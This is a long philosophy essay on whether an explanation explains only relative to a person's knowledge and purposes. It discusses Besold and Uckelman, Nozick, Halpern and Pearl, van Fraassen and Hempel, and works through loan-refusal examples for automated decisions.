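# Whether an explanation explains depends on the person: the argument that no one can settle it for someone else, and what follows for testing and for AI systems

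## The argument and where it comes from

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or is so. Philosophers disagree about what makes an answer an explanation. Many treat explanation as a relation between facts that holds or doesn't, no matter who is asking. Others think an answer explains only relative to a particular person, because people know different things and ask for different purposes. The dispute became a practical matter once organisations used software to make decisions about loans, medical treatment and donor organs, and people began to ask why those decisions had gone against them.

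*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), by the computer scientist Tarek Besold and the philosopher Sara Uckelman, opens with a bank that turns down a loan application. When the applicant asks why, the bank tells her that its algorithm outputted a "no". This is a true reason, since the bank did act on the output, but it explains almost nothing to her. She already knew the answer was no, and she learns only that a program produced it. Besold and Uckelman compare this to a parent who says "Because I said so" when a child asks why she can't have a second piece of candy. The parent has also given a reason, but it only appeals to authority and gives no insight into how the decision was made. They write that the bank's reply is "often" no explanation, and their own view supports that qualification, because an applicant who suspected a hostile clerk would learn something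 from hearing that no clerk was involved.

The Court of Justice of the European Union describes a real case of this kind in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The judges held that EU data protection law requires Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. So a firm can disclose its whole procedure and still fail to explain the decision if the customer can't follow it.

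Philosophers and computer scientists have names for the parts of such an exchange. The explanandum is the event or fact to be explained (here, the refusal), and the explanans is whatever someone offers to explain it. The terms come from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which used them more strictly, for sentences, so that the explanandum was the sentence describing the phenomenon. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach AI researchers about explanation, Miller (2018) uses "explainer" for the one who gives an explanation and "explainee" for the one who receives it. He also separates three meanings of "explanation": the mental work of finding the causes, the resulting answer, and the communication of that answer to someone else. The bank may have found the causes and have a correct answer on file,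 but it fails to communicate that answer to the applicant.

A person's epistemic state is what she knows, believes and considers possible, including her beliefs about how things work. Logicians have formal models of such states, but Besold and Uckelman's argument doesn't use them.

### Nozick's relation

Besold and Uckelman approach explanation through decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. They argue that a sound theory of choice is not enough for a system that makes decisions about people, because someone has to communicate each decision to a person who may need to accept the outcome as well as follow the reasoning. They call what is missing "the explanatory gap". To say what would fill it, they first need an account of what an explanation is, and they think the standard philosophical accounts are of little use here.

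The account they pick out for criticism is Robert Nozick's, from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In a chapter on why there is something rather than nothing, Nozick also takes up the question whether everything has an explanation. For that purpose he stipulates a relation, E, which holds between X and Y when X correctly explains Y. He gives it three properties:

- It is irreflexive: nothing explains itself.
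- It is asymmetric: if X explains Y, then Y does not explain X.
- It is transitive: if X explains Y and Y explains Z, then X explains Z.

A relation with these properties is a strict partial order, like "is an ancestor of". (Asymmetry already implies irreflexivity, because if X explained X, asymmetry would require that X not explain X.) Nozick's relation orders all truths in this way, and it covers explanations that nobody has found yet. It has two places, one for what explains and one for what is explained, and no third place for a person. So whether X explains Y, like whether Anne is Bob's ancestor, does not depend on who is asking.

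Besold and Uckelman object that Nozick asserts all this without arguing that explanation is a relation of this type or saying whether it relates facts, events or propositions. They also doubt each of the three properties. They argue against irreflexivity that brute facts, if there are any, explain themselves. This objection is weak, because a brute fact is usually taken to be a fact that nothing explains, not even itself.

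Their example against asymmetry is better. In set theory, mathematicians can prove Zorn's Lemma from the Axiom of Choice, and the Axiom of Choice from Zorn's Lemma. Each, together with the proof, can explain the other, and which one explains which depends partly on the one a student met first. Their argument against transitivity is that in a long enough chain, each link can explain the next while the first no longer explains the last. They give no example of such a chain, but one of Miller's fits. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet an adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without mentioning the Big Bang.

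The complaint that matters most for the loan is that Nozick leaves no room to distinguish explanations from reasons. The algorithm's output led to the refusal. If that is enough for the relation to hold, the bank has explained the refusal correctly, and the applicant's dissatisfaction doesn't change that. Besold and Uckelman want a theory on which her dissatisfaction counts. They still accept that a relation between events is sometimes sufficient for having an explanation, but they say it is not always sufficient and not necessary.

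### Five answers about a red car

Their own account starts with the question "Why is that car red?" They list five answers, any of which could be a good reason, and in a footnote they describe a setting for each answer in which someone might ask the question.

| Answer | Setting in which it explains |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with wavelengths of roughly 625–740 nm. | A school physics class is watching cars drive by. |
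| Someone painted it red. | Police are searching for a blue car with a known number plate, and the car they find is red. |
| No one painted it blue. | A workshop is processing an order to turn red cars into blue ones. |
| Its owner's favourite colour is red. | A dealership is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue. |
| The dealer had no cars in other colours when the owner bought it. | People are talking about the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours. |

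All five answers could be true of the same car, so which one counts as the explanation depends on the setting. A remark about wavelengths doesn't help a police officer who has the right number plate on a car of the wrong colour, and a physics teacher won't accept "someone painted it" from a pupil.

According to Besold and Uckelman, whether an explanation explains depends on what the asker knows and believes, why she asks this question and not another, and what she hopes to do with the answer. They call this the epistemic dimension of explanation. It is broader than an epistemic state in the ordinary sense because it includes her purposes. The five settings differ mainly in purpose, since one person could pass through all five in a week, as a pupil's parent, a detective's friend and a car buyer, with much the same knowledge. To show the part knowledge plays, Besold and Uckelman add the case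 of someone who asks about the car but has no concept of wavelengths, reflection or light as an abstract thing. The physics answer is uninformative to her, whatever her purpose in asking.

### Three conditions

From examples like these Besold and Uckelman draw three conditions that a reason must meet to count as a "practical explanation" in a given context:

1. It is relevant to the purpose of the question.
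2. It gives the hearer the power to act in a more informed way.
3. It need not be strictly true, but it is at least an approximation of the truth.

Relevance comes from the need that leads someone to ask for an explanation, an "epistemic longing." This need limits both what can count as an answer and what kind of answer will do. For example, the asker may want to know a thing's mechanism or its purpose.

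The requirement about action is broader than it sounds. Besold and Uckelman take it from the way scientists talk about explanatory power. A theory with more explanatory power lets scientists explain further phenomena, make new predictions and understand more than before, and all of these count as actions. The loan applicant can do none of them if she learns only that an algorithm outputted a "no". She would be better placed if she learned which figure in her file had counted against her and by how much it would have to change. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly suggests that, in automated credit assessments, it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

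Besold and Uckelman disagree with most of the earlier literature about whether an explanation must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim required every sentence in the explanans to be true. They considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation for a while and stop being one when new evidence came in. People ordinarily say in such a case that it never was a correct explanation. Besold and Uckelman accept a similar consequence. On their view, a theory can explain now and lose all its explanatory power once a better one replaces it, although it need not. Newtonian mechanics, for example, still explains a good deal. They point to the twentieth century's successive models of the atom, from Thomson's through Rutherford's and Bohr's to the wave-mechanical one. Scientists describe these models as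 having increasing explanatory power, which would make no sense if every model short of the strict truth explained nothing.

Besold and Uckelman set aside the question of how much truth is enough as important but too large for the paper, which leaves the condition a bit unsteady. Their test case is thunder. Zeus throwing his thunderbolt, Thor banging his hammer and Leigong beating his drum can each, in the right context, satisfy a listener's longing and give her something to do, such as sacrificing to the god to make it stop. All three stories fall well short of the truth. If approximate truth is a necessary condition, as the list has it, they should not be explanations at all. But Besold and Uckelman conclude that they are "not very good explanations", which makes truth affect how good an explanation is, not whether it counts as one.

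### The four steps

Besold and Uckelman draw three consequences from their conditions. The first is that the same reason can be an explanation in one context and not in another. The second is that a single event can have several explanations, with no need for an account of how they fit together. There is no reason, for example, to expect a theory connecting people's favourite colours with the wavelengths of light. The third, which has the largest claims attached to it, is that nobody can "determine" whether a reason explains something to another person, since what each individual knows and believes is "private". They immediately apply this to artificial systems, then give a history of explanation in AI and four requirements that a system's explanations should meet.

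In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Whether something explains an event to a person depends on that person's epistemic state.
2. Epistemic states are private.
3. So no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else.
4. So a decision system has no single answer guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone.

The examples of the red car, the atom and the thunder gods all concern step 1, where "epistemic state" has to be read broadly enough to include the asker's purposes. Steps 2 to 4 get two sentences in total, with no example or defence. Readers have to supply the missing reasoning before they can judge the argument, and there is more than one way to do so.

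Calling an epistemic state "private" could mean only that it belongs to one person, as her memories do, or it could mean that nobody else can find out what is in it. Step 3 seems to need the second, stronger sense, along with an unstated premise that nobody can determine something that depends on facts hidden from them. "Determine" could also mean either knowing for certain or judging correctly on good evidence, which is roughly what a teacher tries to do when she marks an exam.

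Step 4 can also be argued for in two ways. The first relies on privacy. Since nobody can check whether an answer explains to each person, nobody can guarantee that it does. The second relies on differences between people. An answer pitched for a physics class will fail someone who has never heard of wavelengths, even if the explainer knows everything about both audiences. The privacy argument leads to the claim that no one can be sure an answer works for everybody, while the argument from differences leads towards the claim that no answer does. Besold and Uckelman write "guaranteed", which suits the claim about being sure, but their examples are all about differences between contexts and people. A bank that could read every applicant's mind would no longer have the privacy problem, but it would still have to find one letter that explains the refusal to all of them.

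## How the same answer explains to one person and not to another

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gives an example of how an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Mr Johansson has lung cancer, and he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not that asbestos causes cancer needs to be told about that link. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer but not where Mr Johansson worked needs to be told about his job. Neither would learn anything from the other's explanation. Besold and Uckelman's five settings for the red car differ mainly in the purpose of the question, whereas these two people ask the same question for the same purpose and differ only in what they already know.

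Halpern and Pearl (2014), in *Causes and Explanations*, adopt this example and the idea behind it, but not Gärdenfors's formal definition. For Gärdenfors, an explanation makes an event less surprising. A explains E to a person if she is certain of E, is not certain about A, and would have found E more likely given A before she was certain of E. In symbols, the last condition is Pr⁻(E | A) > Pr⁻(E), where Pr⁻ is her probability at that earlier time. Under this definition, a falling barometer can count as an explanation of rain because it makes rain more likely, even though it doesn't cause the rain. Halpern and Pearl therefore require an explanation to name a cause.

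### Causes and possible situations

A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. For example, a bank might refuse a loan to anyone whose recorded debt exceeds 40% of income or who missed a payment in the past year, and accept everyone else. A model of this rule needs three variables, each of which is either 1 or 0. *Debt* is 1 if the applicant's debt is above the limit, *Missed* is 1 if she missed a payment, and *Refused* is 1 if the bank turns her down. The bank's rule is the equation *Refused* = max(*Debt*, *Missed*).

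Factors outside the model, not its equations, determine whether a particular applicant is in debt. Halpern and Pearl call a full specification of those factors a context, written *u*. A model *M* together with a context is a situation, (*M*, *u*). The situation determines what happened and what would have happened if someone had changed one of the variables.

The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the event would have happened without it. An applicant with high debt and no missed payment would have got the loan if her debt had been lower, so her debt caused the refusal. The test fails for someone who has high debt and also missed a payment, because either one alone is enough for a refusal. Halpern and Pearl address this by allowing some other variables to be set to different values first. If *Missed* is set to 0, meaning no missed payment, lowering the debt would change the decision,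 so the debt counts as a cause. The missed payment also counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

More exactly, *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of an event φ in a situation if both are true there and other variables can be set so that changing *X* would prevent φ but leaving *X* alone would not. φ must also still occur if any of those other variables return to their actual values while *X* stays at *x*. An actual cause is a sufficient cause with no unnecessary parts.

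Halpern and Pearl represent a person's epistemic state by the set *K* of situations she considers possible. When she knows the model and is unsure only of the context, *X* = *x* explains φ relative to *K* under four conditions:

- EX1: φ is true in every situation in *K*. She is sure that the event happened.
- EX2: *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of φ in every situation in *K* where *X* = *x* is true. She can see that it would be a cause if it were true.
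- EX3: No smaller part of *X* = *x* satisfies EX2. The explanation has no padding.
- EX4: *X* = *x* is false in some situation in *K* and true in another. She doesn't already know it, and she hasn't ruled it out.

Clauses EX1, EX2 and EX4 all refer to *K*, and EX3 does so through EX2. So if two people consider different situations possible, the same statement can satisfy the definition for one and not the other.

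### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose the bank refuses three applicants whose records all show debt at 46% of income and no missed payments. Ana knows the bank's rule but not her record. Ben, who is self-employed, knows his record but not the rule, and he suspects that the bank turns down self-employed people and ignores debt. Cleo knows both the rule and her record, and asks what the limit is for.

| Applicant | Rule she or he considers possible | Record she or he considers possible |
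|---|---|---|
| Ana | The actual rule | High debt only, a missed payment only, or both |
| Ben | The actual rule, or a rule against the self-employed | The actual record |
| Cleo | The actual rule | The actual record |

The bank tells Ana that her debt is above 40% of her income. It refused her in all three situations she considers possible, so EX1 holds. Her debt is high in two of them and is a sufficient cause of the refusal in both, including the one where she also missed a payment, so EX2 holds. The answer has only one part, so nothing can be removed from it, and EX3 holds. Until now she thought it possible that she had only missed a payment, so EX4 holds. The debt figure therefore explains the refusal to Ana. Telling her the rule would not explain it, because she would still consider all three situations possible.

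The definition also wrongly accepts "You missed a payment", which is false but passes all four clauses for Ana in the same way. Halpern and Pearl deliberately left truth out of the basic definition, but they note that anyone who wants it can add the actual context and require the explanation to be true there.

Ben's case needs the more general definition, in which *K* can contain different models as well as different contexts. An explanation is then a pair (ψ, *X* = *x*), where ψ is causal information that rules out some of the models and *X* = *x* is a fact, as before. EX2 now applies only to situations whose model fits ψ. For Ben, ψ could be "the bank refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income", and the fact is his high debt.

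The bank refused him under both of the rules he considers possible, which satisfies EX1. Only the actual rule fits ψ, and under that rule his debt caused the refusal, so EX2 holds. He can't do without ψ, because under the rule against the self-employed his debt caused nothing. That takes care of EX3. (EX3 even trims the answer a little. If Ben also considered a rule with a debt limit and no mention of missed payments, the bank would have to leave missed payments out, since they had nothing to do with his refusal.)

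But the answer fails EX4, because even the general version requires the person not to know the *fact*, and Ben knows that his debt is 46% of his income. Taken literally, the definition implies that the rule doesn't explain the refusal to him. It also excludes half of the example that Halpern and Pearl started from, the person who knows about Mr Johansson's job and needs to hear about asbestos. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, point out this gap in the general version and consider a weaker clause, which only requires the person to think it possible that the fact was not a cause. Ben does think this is possible, so his answer passes under that clause.

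Another repair keeps EX4 and changes the model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which extends Halpern and Pearl's approach, describes how to turn uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about the context by adding an outside variable whose value determines which model holds. Halpern and Pearl don't allow outside variables in explanations, but a modeller can add an ordinary variable, *Rule*, that copies the outside one. The rule the bank applies is then one more fact that Ben doesn't know. It is also a cause of the refusal in Halpern and Pearl's sense, because if Ben had been an employee, the choice between the two rules would have made the difference. So "the bank applies a 40% debt limit" passes all four clauses. This seems a fair way to describe Ben's position, because people at the bank chose the rule and could have chosen differently.

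Neither repair helps Cleo. She considers only one situation possible, so she already knows or has ruled out every fact in the model, and no answer can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl accept this result. They say that when someone already knows why an event happened, there is no explanation left to give her. Cleo still has a question about what the limit is for, but none of the three variables concerns that.

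### Partial explanations

In practice an answer seldom excludes every other possibility. Halpern and Pearl use an example from Gärdenfors, in which someone wonders why Victoria is tanned and learns that she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. Most people would accept this as an explanation. But Victoria might have had bad weather there and got her tan at a salon, in which case the holiday didn't cause the tan and EX2 fails. Halpern and Pearl therefore call the holiday a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she went. If the chance of sun was 0.9, the goodness is 0.9.

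The same can happen to Ana. Suppose she has heard that managers sometimes waive the debt limit without telling the applicant. She then has to allow that a manager may have waived it for her and that the bank refused her over a missed payment. If she gives this a probability of 5% once she hears about her debt, the debt figure is a partial explanation for her, with a goodness of 0.95. The same figure would be a full explanation for her sister, who has never heard of waivers.

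An answer can have high goodness without being useful. For someone who is almost certain that there was oxygen around a forest fire, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation, although it hardly makes the fire less surprising. Halpern and Pearl measure that reduction in surprise separately, as explanatory power, and they admit that their definition gives no way to trade it off against goodness.

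### What the question adds

Halpern and Pearl start from a fixed event and ask what would explain it to someone. But in conversation, people often use the same words to ask about different things. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact the person asks about. The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, including the topic. The relevance relation is the kind of reason she wants. A direct answer has the form "this topic, in contrast to the other alternatives, because A". It is true if the topic and A are true, the other alternatives are false, and A is relevant in the way she asked for. The word "because" adds only this last condition.

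Suppose Ben asks why the bank refused him a loan. If he means "why was I refused rather than accepted?", the debt limit answers his question. If he means "why was I refused outright rather than offered a smaller loan?", it doesn't, because the rule includes nothing about smaller loans. If he is comparing himself with his brother, who earns less and got the loan, he needs to know how their records differ.

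Cleo's question differs in its relevance relation. Van Fraassen points out that someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. Cleo wants the second kind of answer. The bank might tell her that customers above 40% fail to repay much more often, so the limit keeps its losses down. Someone who prefers Halpern and Pearl's method can get the same result by adding a variable for the bank's losses and making the limit depend on it. But the modeller can't tell from their definition that the model needs this variable, and has to learn that from Cleo's question.

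Van Fraassen evaluates answers in a separate step, against the theories and facts that the people in the conversation accept. He looks at how likely the answer is to be true, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether a better answer makes it irrelevant. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. "Janet is a woman" looks like a reason why the university rejected her. But each department admitted women and men at about the same rate, and women more often applied to the departments that were hard to get into. Once someone learns that Janet applied in history, her sex no longer helps explain the rejection. So an answer can look good given what one person accepts, yet be worthless to someone who knows more.

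### Whether anything could explain anything

Van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation. In his example of a warped electrical conductor, even spells cast by witches could count as relevant, because he leaves the quality of the answer to be judged later. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this makes the account trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* reports their argument that, for any two true statements, someone can define a relation that makes the first relevant to the second, and the first then explains the second. Their example is a relation of "astral influence", under which the positions of the stars and planets explain why a person died when she did.

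A defender of van Fraassen can reply that modern science rules out astral influence, and that science is part of the background whenever someone asks for a scientific explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply plausible but disappointing, because it means the background almost entirely determines what counts as an explanation, and a scientific explanation is just one that uses whatever scientists currently accept.

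Besold and Uckelman face the same objection, since they also make relevance depend on context. Their requirement that an answer help a person act doesn't exclude astrology, because astrologers also give their clients advice to act on. They reply that the stories about Zeus, Thor and Leigong are not very good explanations of thunder because they are far from the truth. They say their account therefore avoids the criticism that anything can count as an explanation, and add that "even if that is the case", they can still tell good explanations from bad ones.

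Kitcher and Salmon objected to astral influence counting as an explanation at all. Ranking it last doesn't answer that objection and comes closer to conceding it.

Besold and Uckelman rank explanations higher when they fit better with the knowledge claims "relevant for the context". Zeus's thunderbolt would have fitted very well with what everyone around a farmer in ancient Greece took to be knowledge, while an account of electrical discharge would have meant nothing to her. By the standard of her context, Zeus is a good explanation of lightning. Besold and Uckelman can call it a bad one only if they judge it by what people know now. They are entitled to do that, and they do mention closeness to the truth, but then the quality of an explanation depends partly on something outside the epistemic state of the person who receives it. So their reply works only if they keep approximate truth as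 a standard for everybody.

Halpern and Pearl's basic definition has the same weakness, because it refers only to what a person considers possible. "Zeus threw his thunderbolt" can satisfy every clause for someone whose models all include gods. They remark that people introduce gods to explain what is otherwise inexplicable, much as doctors name a cluster of symptoms, and that adding a named variable to a model can create an explanation where there was none. Their optional requirement that an explanation be true rules out Zeus but not astral influence, because the planets really were where the astrologer says they were.

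The account also needs to require that the fact actually was a cause of the event, as well as looking like one to the person. The explanation that cites the planets fails this requirement. A rough or simplified explanation can still meet it by naming a real cause, which is most of what Besold and Uckelman wanted from approximate truth. With this requirement, what Ana and Ben know affects which cause each of them needs to hear about, but not what caused the refusal.

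### What a person hasn't worked out

If we represent a person's epistemic state as a set of possible situations, the person counts as knowing whatever is true in all of them. This is awkward because mathematical truths hold in every possible situation. Everyone would therefore count as knowing all of mathematics, along with every logical consequence of anything else they know, and no one could learn anything from a proof.

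Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, deals with this by letting *K* contain impossible situations. His example is the question of why 4373 is the sum of two squares. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Suppose someone knows this theorem and sees that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1, but doesn't know whether it is prime. It is prime, so a situation in which it isn't contradicts arithmetic, but *K* has to include such a situation because she considers it possible. She also doesn't know whether 4373 would be the sum of two squares if it weren't prime, so *K* contains one model in which it would be and one in which it wouldn't.

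Relative to this *K*, the explanation is that 4373 is prime *and* leaves a remainder of 1. Halpern uses a revised definition here. At least one part of the explanation must belong to a cause in every situation where the explanation is true, and the whole explanation must guarantee the result in every situation in *K*. The remainder is a cause because, by the theorem, a prime with a different remainder would not be the sum of two squares. But the remainder doesn't guarantee the result alone, because she thinks 4373 might not be prime and might then not be such a sum. Being prime isn't a cause in the model where the number would have been a sum of two squares anyway. So she needs both parts, even though she already knew the remainder. The revised definition allows this because it treats novelty as a separate test of whether an explanation is trivial. The two parts together pass that test, since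 she didn't know that both were true.

Writing out 4373 = 62² + 23² also proves that 4373 is the sum of two squares. Halpern counts it as only a partial explanation, because in some situations in *K* the equation is correct, but 4373 would still have been the sum of two squares if the equation had been false.

The same problem comes up with loans. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan gets the complete code of the scoring program and all the data it used about her. Her score follows logically from these, so under the original definition she is in Cleo's position, with nothing left to explain. But if she can't work through the code, she may still think it possible that her debt made no difference, and a sentence about her debt could explain the refusal to her. A description of her epistemic state therefore has to include how far she has reasoned as well as what information she has. Halpern's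 method can represent this, but it gives no rule for finding out which impossible situations a person has failed to exclude.

### Explanation as communication

Harding and colleagues propose a larger change. They argue that Halpern and Pearl mistook habits of helpful speakers for conditions of explanation. One example is EX3, the ban on padding. Bob finds his milk gone and knows that Charlie, Dana or both of them drank it. If both did, and Bob wants to confront the culprits, a helpful flatmate will name both. EX3 forbids this, because either name alone would be enough to explain the missing milk. Ana would face the same problem if she had also missed a payment. If the bank told her only about her debt, she would pay it down, apply again and be turned down again.

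They also give a counterexample to the weakened version of EX4, the one that Ben's answer satisfied. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether Charlie is also cross because Bob forgot his birthday. He asks Alice, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that this was a cause, so the answer fails even the weakened clause. Yet he learns from it that the birthday isn't a cause, because Alice would have mentioned it if it were.

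In place of these clauses, Harding and colleagues model a conversation. "The bank refused you because *X* = *x*" is true in exactly those situations where *X* = *x* is an actual cause of the refusal. A listener who takes the sentence literally drops the situations where it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The listener also has a decision to make, with a set of possible actions and a reward for each action in each situation. A cooperative speaker picks the answer that will lead the listener to the best action, after subtracting a cost for long or obscure wording. A more sophisticated listener then takes into account why the speaker chose this answer over others, as Bob did with Alice. The goodness of an explanation is the reward the listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward he could have expected without it. (This is a different quantity from the goodness of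 a partial explanation.)

Ben's case shows how it works. Before he applies again he can either pay down his debt or look for a salaried job, but he can't manage both. Say the reward is 1 if he then gets the loan and 0 if he doesn't, and he thinks the two possible rules equally likely. Without an explanation he might as well toss a coin, and his expected reward is 0.5. Now the bank tells him that it refused him because his debt is 46% of his income. He knew the figure already. But the sentence is false if the bank only cares about self-employment, so he drops that rule, pays down his debt and gets a reward of 1. The explanation has a goodness of 0.5, although every fact in it was old news to him. (He would still have to ask how far down the debt has to go.)

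This account includes a person's purposes, which Halpern and Pearl's *K* does not. Harding and colleagues describe a house that burned down because it had a thatched roof and there was a drought. Bob knows both facts but not what causes fires, and he considers four causal structures possible. Learning that the thatch was a cause would rule out one of them, and so would learning that the drought was a cause, so the two statements are equally informative. But if Bob's own house is thatched and he is deciding whether to replace the roof, only the statement about the thatch helps him decide.

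Harding and colleagues discuss a well-known example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites multiple haemorrhage as the cause of death, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake block and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded from such examples that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues think all four people cite parts of one causal model, and each picks the part that matters for the decision their audience has to make.

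Most of Besold and Uckelman's answers about the red car fit this diagnosis. The paint, the owner's taste and the dealer's stock could all be causes in a single history of the car. The answer about wavelengths is harder to fit, because reflecting light of a certain wavelength is closer to what redness consists in than to an earlier event that made the car red. Harding and colleagues think their formalism could also handle non-causal dependence, but they leave that for later work.

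The account has some experimental support. When an event needed two causes together, people tend to cite the more unusual one, and when either would have been enough, they tend to cite the more usual one. The model predicts both patterns if the speaker assumes the listener wants to be able to influence such events in future.

The model also can't represent someone who learns from an explanation that a certain factor exists, because all the situations a listener considers possible must contain the same variables. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and note that explanations are often most useful in these cases. A loan applicant who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio is in this position, as is Besold and Uckelman's asker with no concept of wavelengths.

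The two accounts differ on Cleo's case. For Halpern and Pearl, nothing in the three-variable model explains the refusal to her. For Harding and colleagues, "because your debt is 46% of your income" names a real cause, so it is an explanation even when the bank gives it to Cleo, though one with a goodness of zero. On their view, an applicant's knowledge and plans determine how much an explanation helps her, but not whether it is one. Besold and Uckelman's first premise is compatible with this if explaining something *to* a person means helping her understand it. If the premise means that the bank's sentence stops being an explanation when Cleo reads it, it needs further argument.

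## Whether anything explains independently of a person

Many philosophers would say that the bank's sentence is an explanation whoever reads it. Their best case comes from Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965). But Hempel grants most of the first premise that Besold and Uckelman stated half a century later. He writes that to explain something to a person is to make that person understand it. The same account may explain an event to one person and not to another, who might find it unintelligible or irrelevant, or might not think that anything needed explaining. He calls this the pragmatic sense of "explanation".

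Hempel replies that "proof" has a pragmatic sense too. A beginner in geometry may be fully convinced by an argument that a mathematician would reject, and may not understand the mathematician's own proof. The psychologist Jean Piaget studied what children of different ages accept as proof. But once mathematicians have formalised a theory, they can define a proof in it without mentioning anybody, so whether an argument proves a theorem doesn't depend on who finds it convincing. Hempel wanted a concept of scientific explanation that is independent of people in the same way.

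His deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means lawful) covers explanations that rely on exceptionless laws. The explanans must consist of true sentences, and the explanandum must follow from them logically. At least one of those sentences must be a law of nature without which the explanandum would not follow.

Hempel gives an example of how the two senses differ. A man noticed that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Hearing this might satisfy him even if he didn't know how a thermostat works, but the explanation relies on laws about thermostats whether he knows them or not.

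People can also be satisfied when they have no explanation at all. As Hempel remarks, "Familiarity breeds content, but no insight." Some writers accounted for telepathy by saying that a common subconscious joins all minds, as the sea floor joins islands. This is easy to picture, but it gives no reason to expect telepathy and doesn't indicate when it would happen.

### One explanation with different parts missing

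Hempel also notices that people who ask for an explanation may lack different things. The man with the television needed a fact, while scientists often want a law. Someone else may know the facts and the laws but still need to see how the result follows from them.

This gives realists about explanation a good answer to the cases of Ana and Ben. Realists think that an explanation holds or fails to hold regardless of what anyone knows, so they can say that the full argument is the same for both: the bank refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, your debt is 46%, so the bank refused you. Ana is missing the second premise and Ben is missing the first. The applicant who had all the code and data but couldn't work through them was missing the step from the premises to the conclusion. Cleo has the whole argument and is asking a different question, about what the limit is for.

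The realist can treat the red car similarly. Hempel points out that nobody ever explains an event in all its aspects. The aspects of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would include the exact path of the lava and the fact that certain victims' remains are now in a museum in Naples. People explain *that* something was the case, and which aspect they mean depends on the context. The police officer wants to know why a car with this number plate is red when it should be blue. The physics class wants to know what it is about the surface that makes it look red. The realist says that the asker's purpose matters only for choosing the question, and that once the question is spelled out, the right answer no longer depends on who asked it.

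Other philosophers started from the person. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* describes how Sylvain Bromberger analysed sentences such as "Someone explained to somebody how World War II might have been avoided". Bromberger worked out in detail what state of puzzlement the listener must be in, but admitted that his account gave no standards for deciding which explanations are correct. An account of what it is to explain something to someone can be right without settling that question.

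### What takes the place of validity

Explanations resemble proofs less in how they are checked. A mathematician checks a formal proof line by line, asking whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If every line passes, the argument is a proof. But an argument can be logically valid and have only true premises without being an explanation.

Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, discusses a pendulum that shows the problem. The time *t* that a simple pendulum takes for a full swing depends on its length *l* and the acceleration of free fall *g*:

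t = 2π√(l/g)

A pendulum one metre long therefore takes about 2 seconds. Anyone who knows that it takes 2 seconds can also use the formula to work out that it is about a metre long. Both arguments are valid and use the same law. Yet most people think that the length explains the time but not the other way round. Hempel put this down to a habit of expecting every explanation to be causal, and he accepted both arguments.

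Another example is harder to accept. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, John Jones is a male who regularly takes them, and so John Jones fails to get pregnant. Hu replies on Hempel's behalf that the first sentence isn't a genuine law. But that reply requires a way to tell laws from other true generalisations, and Hempel never found one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no account of laws has won general acceptance since, and biology and economics contain many generalisations that seem to explain things without meeting the usual criteria for laws. The bank's debt limit meets even fewer of those criteria, since the bank could change it tomorrow.

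Hempel has no formal test for explanation to match the one for proof, but it doesn't follow that the missing ingredient is a person. The backwards pendulum seems to fail as an explanation because the time of the swing didn't make the pendulum a metre long, and the pills seem to fail because they did nothing to keep John Jones from getting pregnant. Those facts don't depend on what anyone believes. Van Fraassen disagrees in a similar case, arguing that the length of a shadow can sometimes explain the height of the pole that casts it, for example if someone built the pole to cast a shadow of that length. But in that case the builder's wish for such a shadow led to the height, so the cause still comes first.

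The comparison also helps Besold and Uckelman a little. A proof can be independent of people, but it is always relative to a theory with certain axioms and rules. For example, whether Zorn's Lemma needs a proof from the Axiom of Choice, or the other way round, depends on which of them the theory starts with.

### Causes that do the explaining

A realist can also drop the comparison with proof and appeal directly to causes, as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim roughly did. According to the encyclopedia article *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*, he held that explanations rest on objective relations between events. Causation is one such relation, but he allowed others, such as supervenience, where one set of facts can't differ unless another set does. The colour of a car plausibly supervenes on the physical properties of its surface, so Kim's view has room for the answer about wavelengths, which was hard to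 fit into causal accounts. His view also specifies what kind of relation an explanation reports, which Nozick left open. It rules out astrological explanations of a person's death, because the planets have no such relation to the death.

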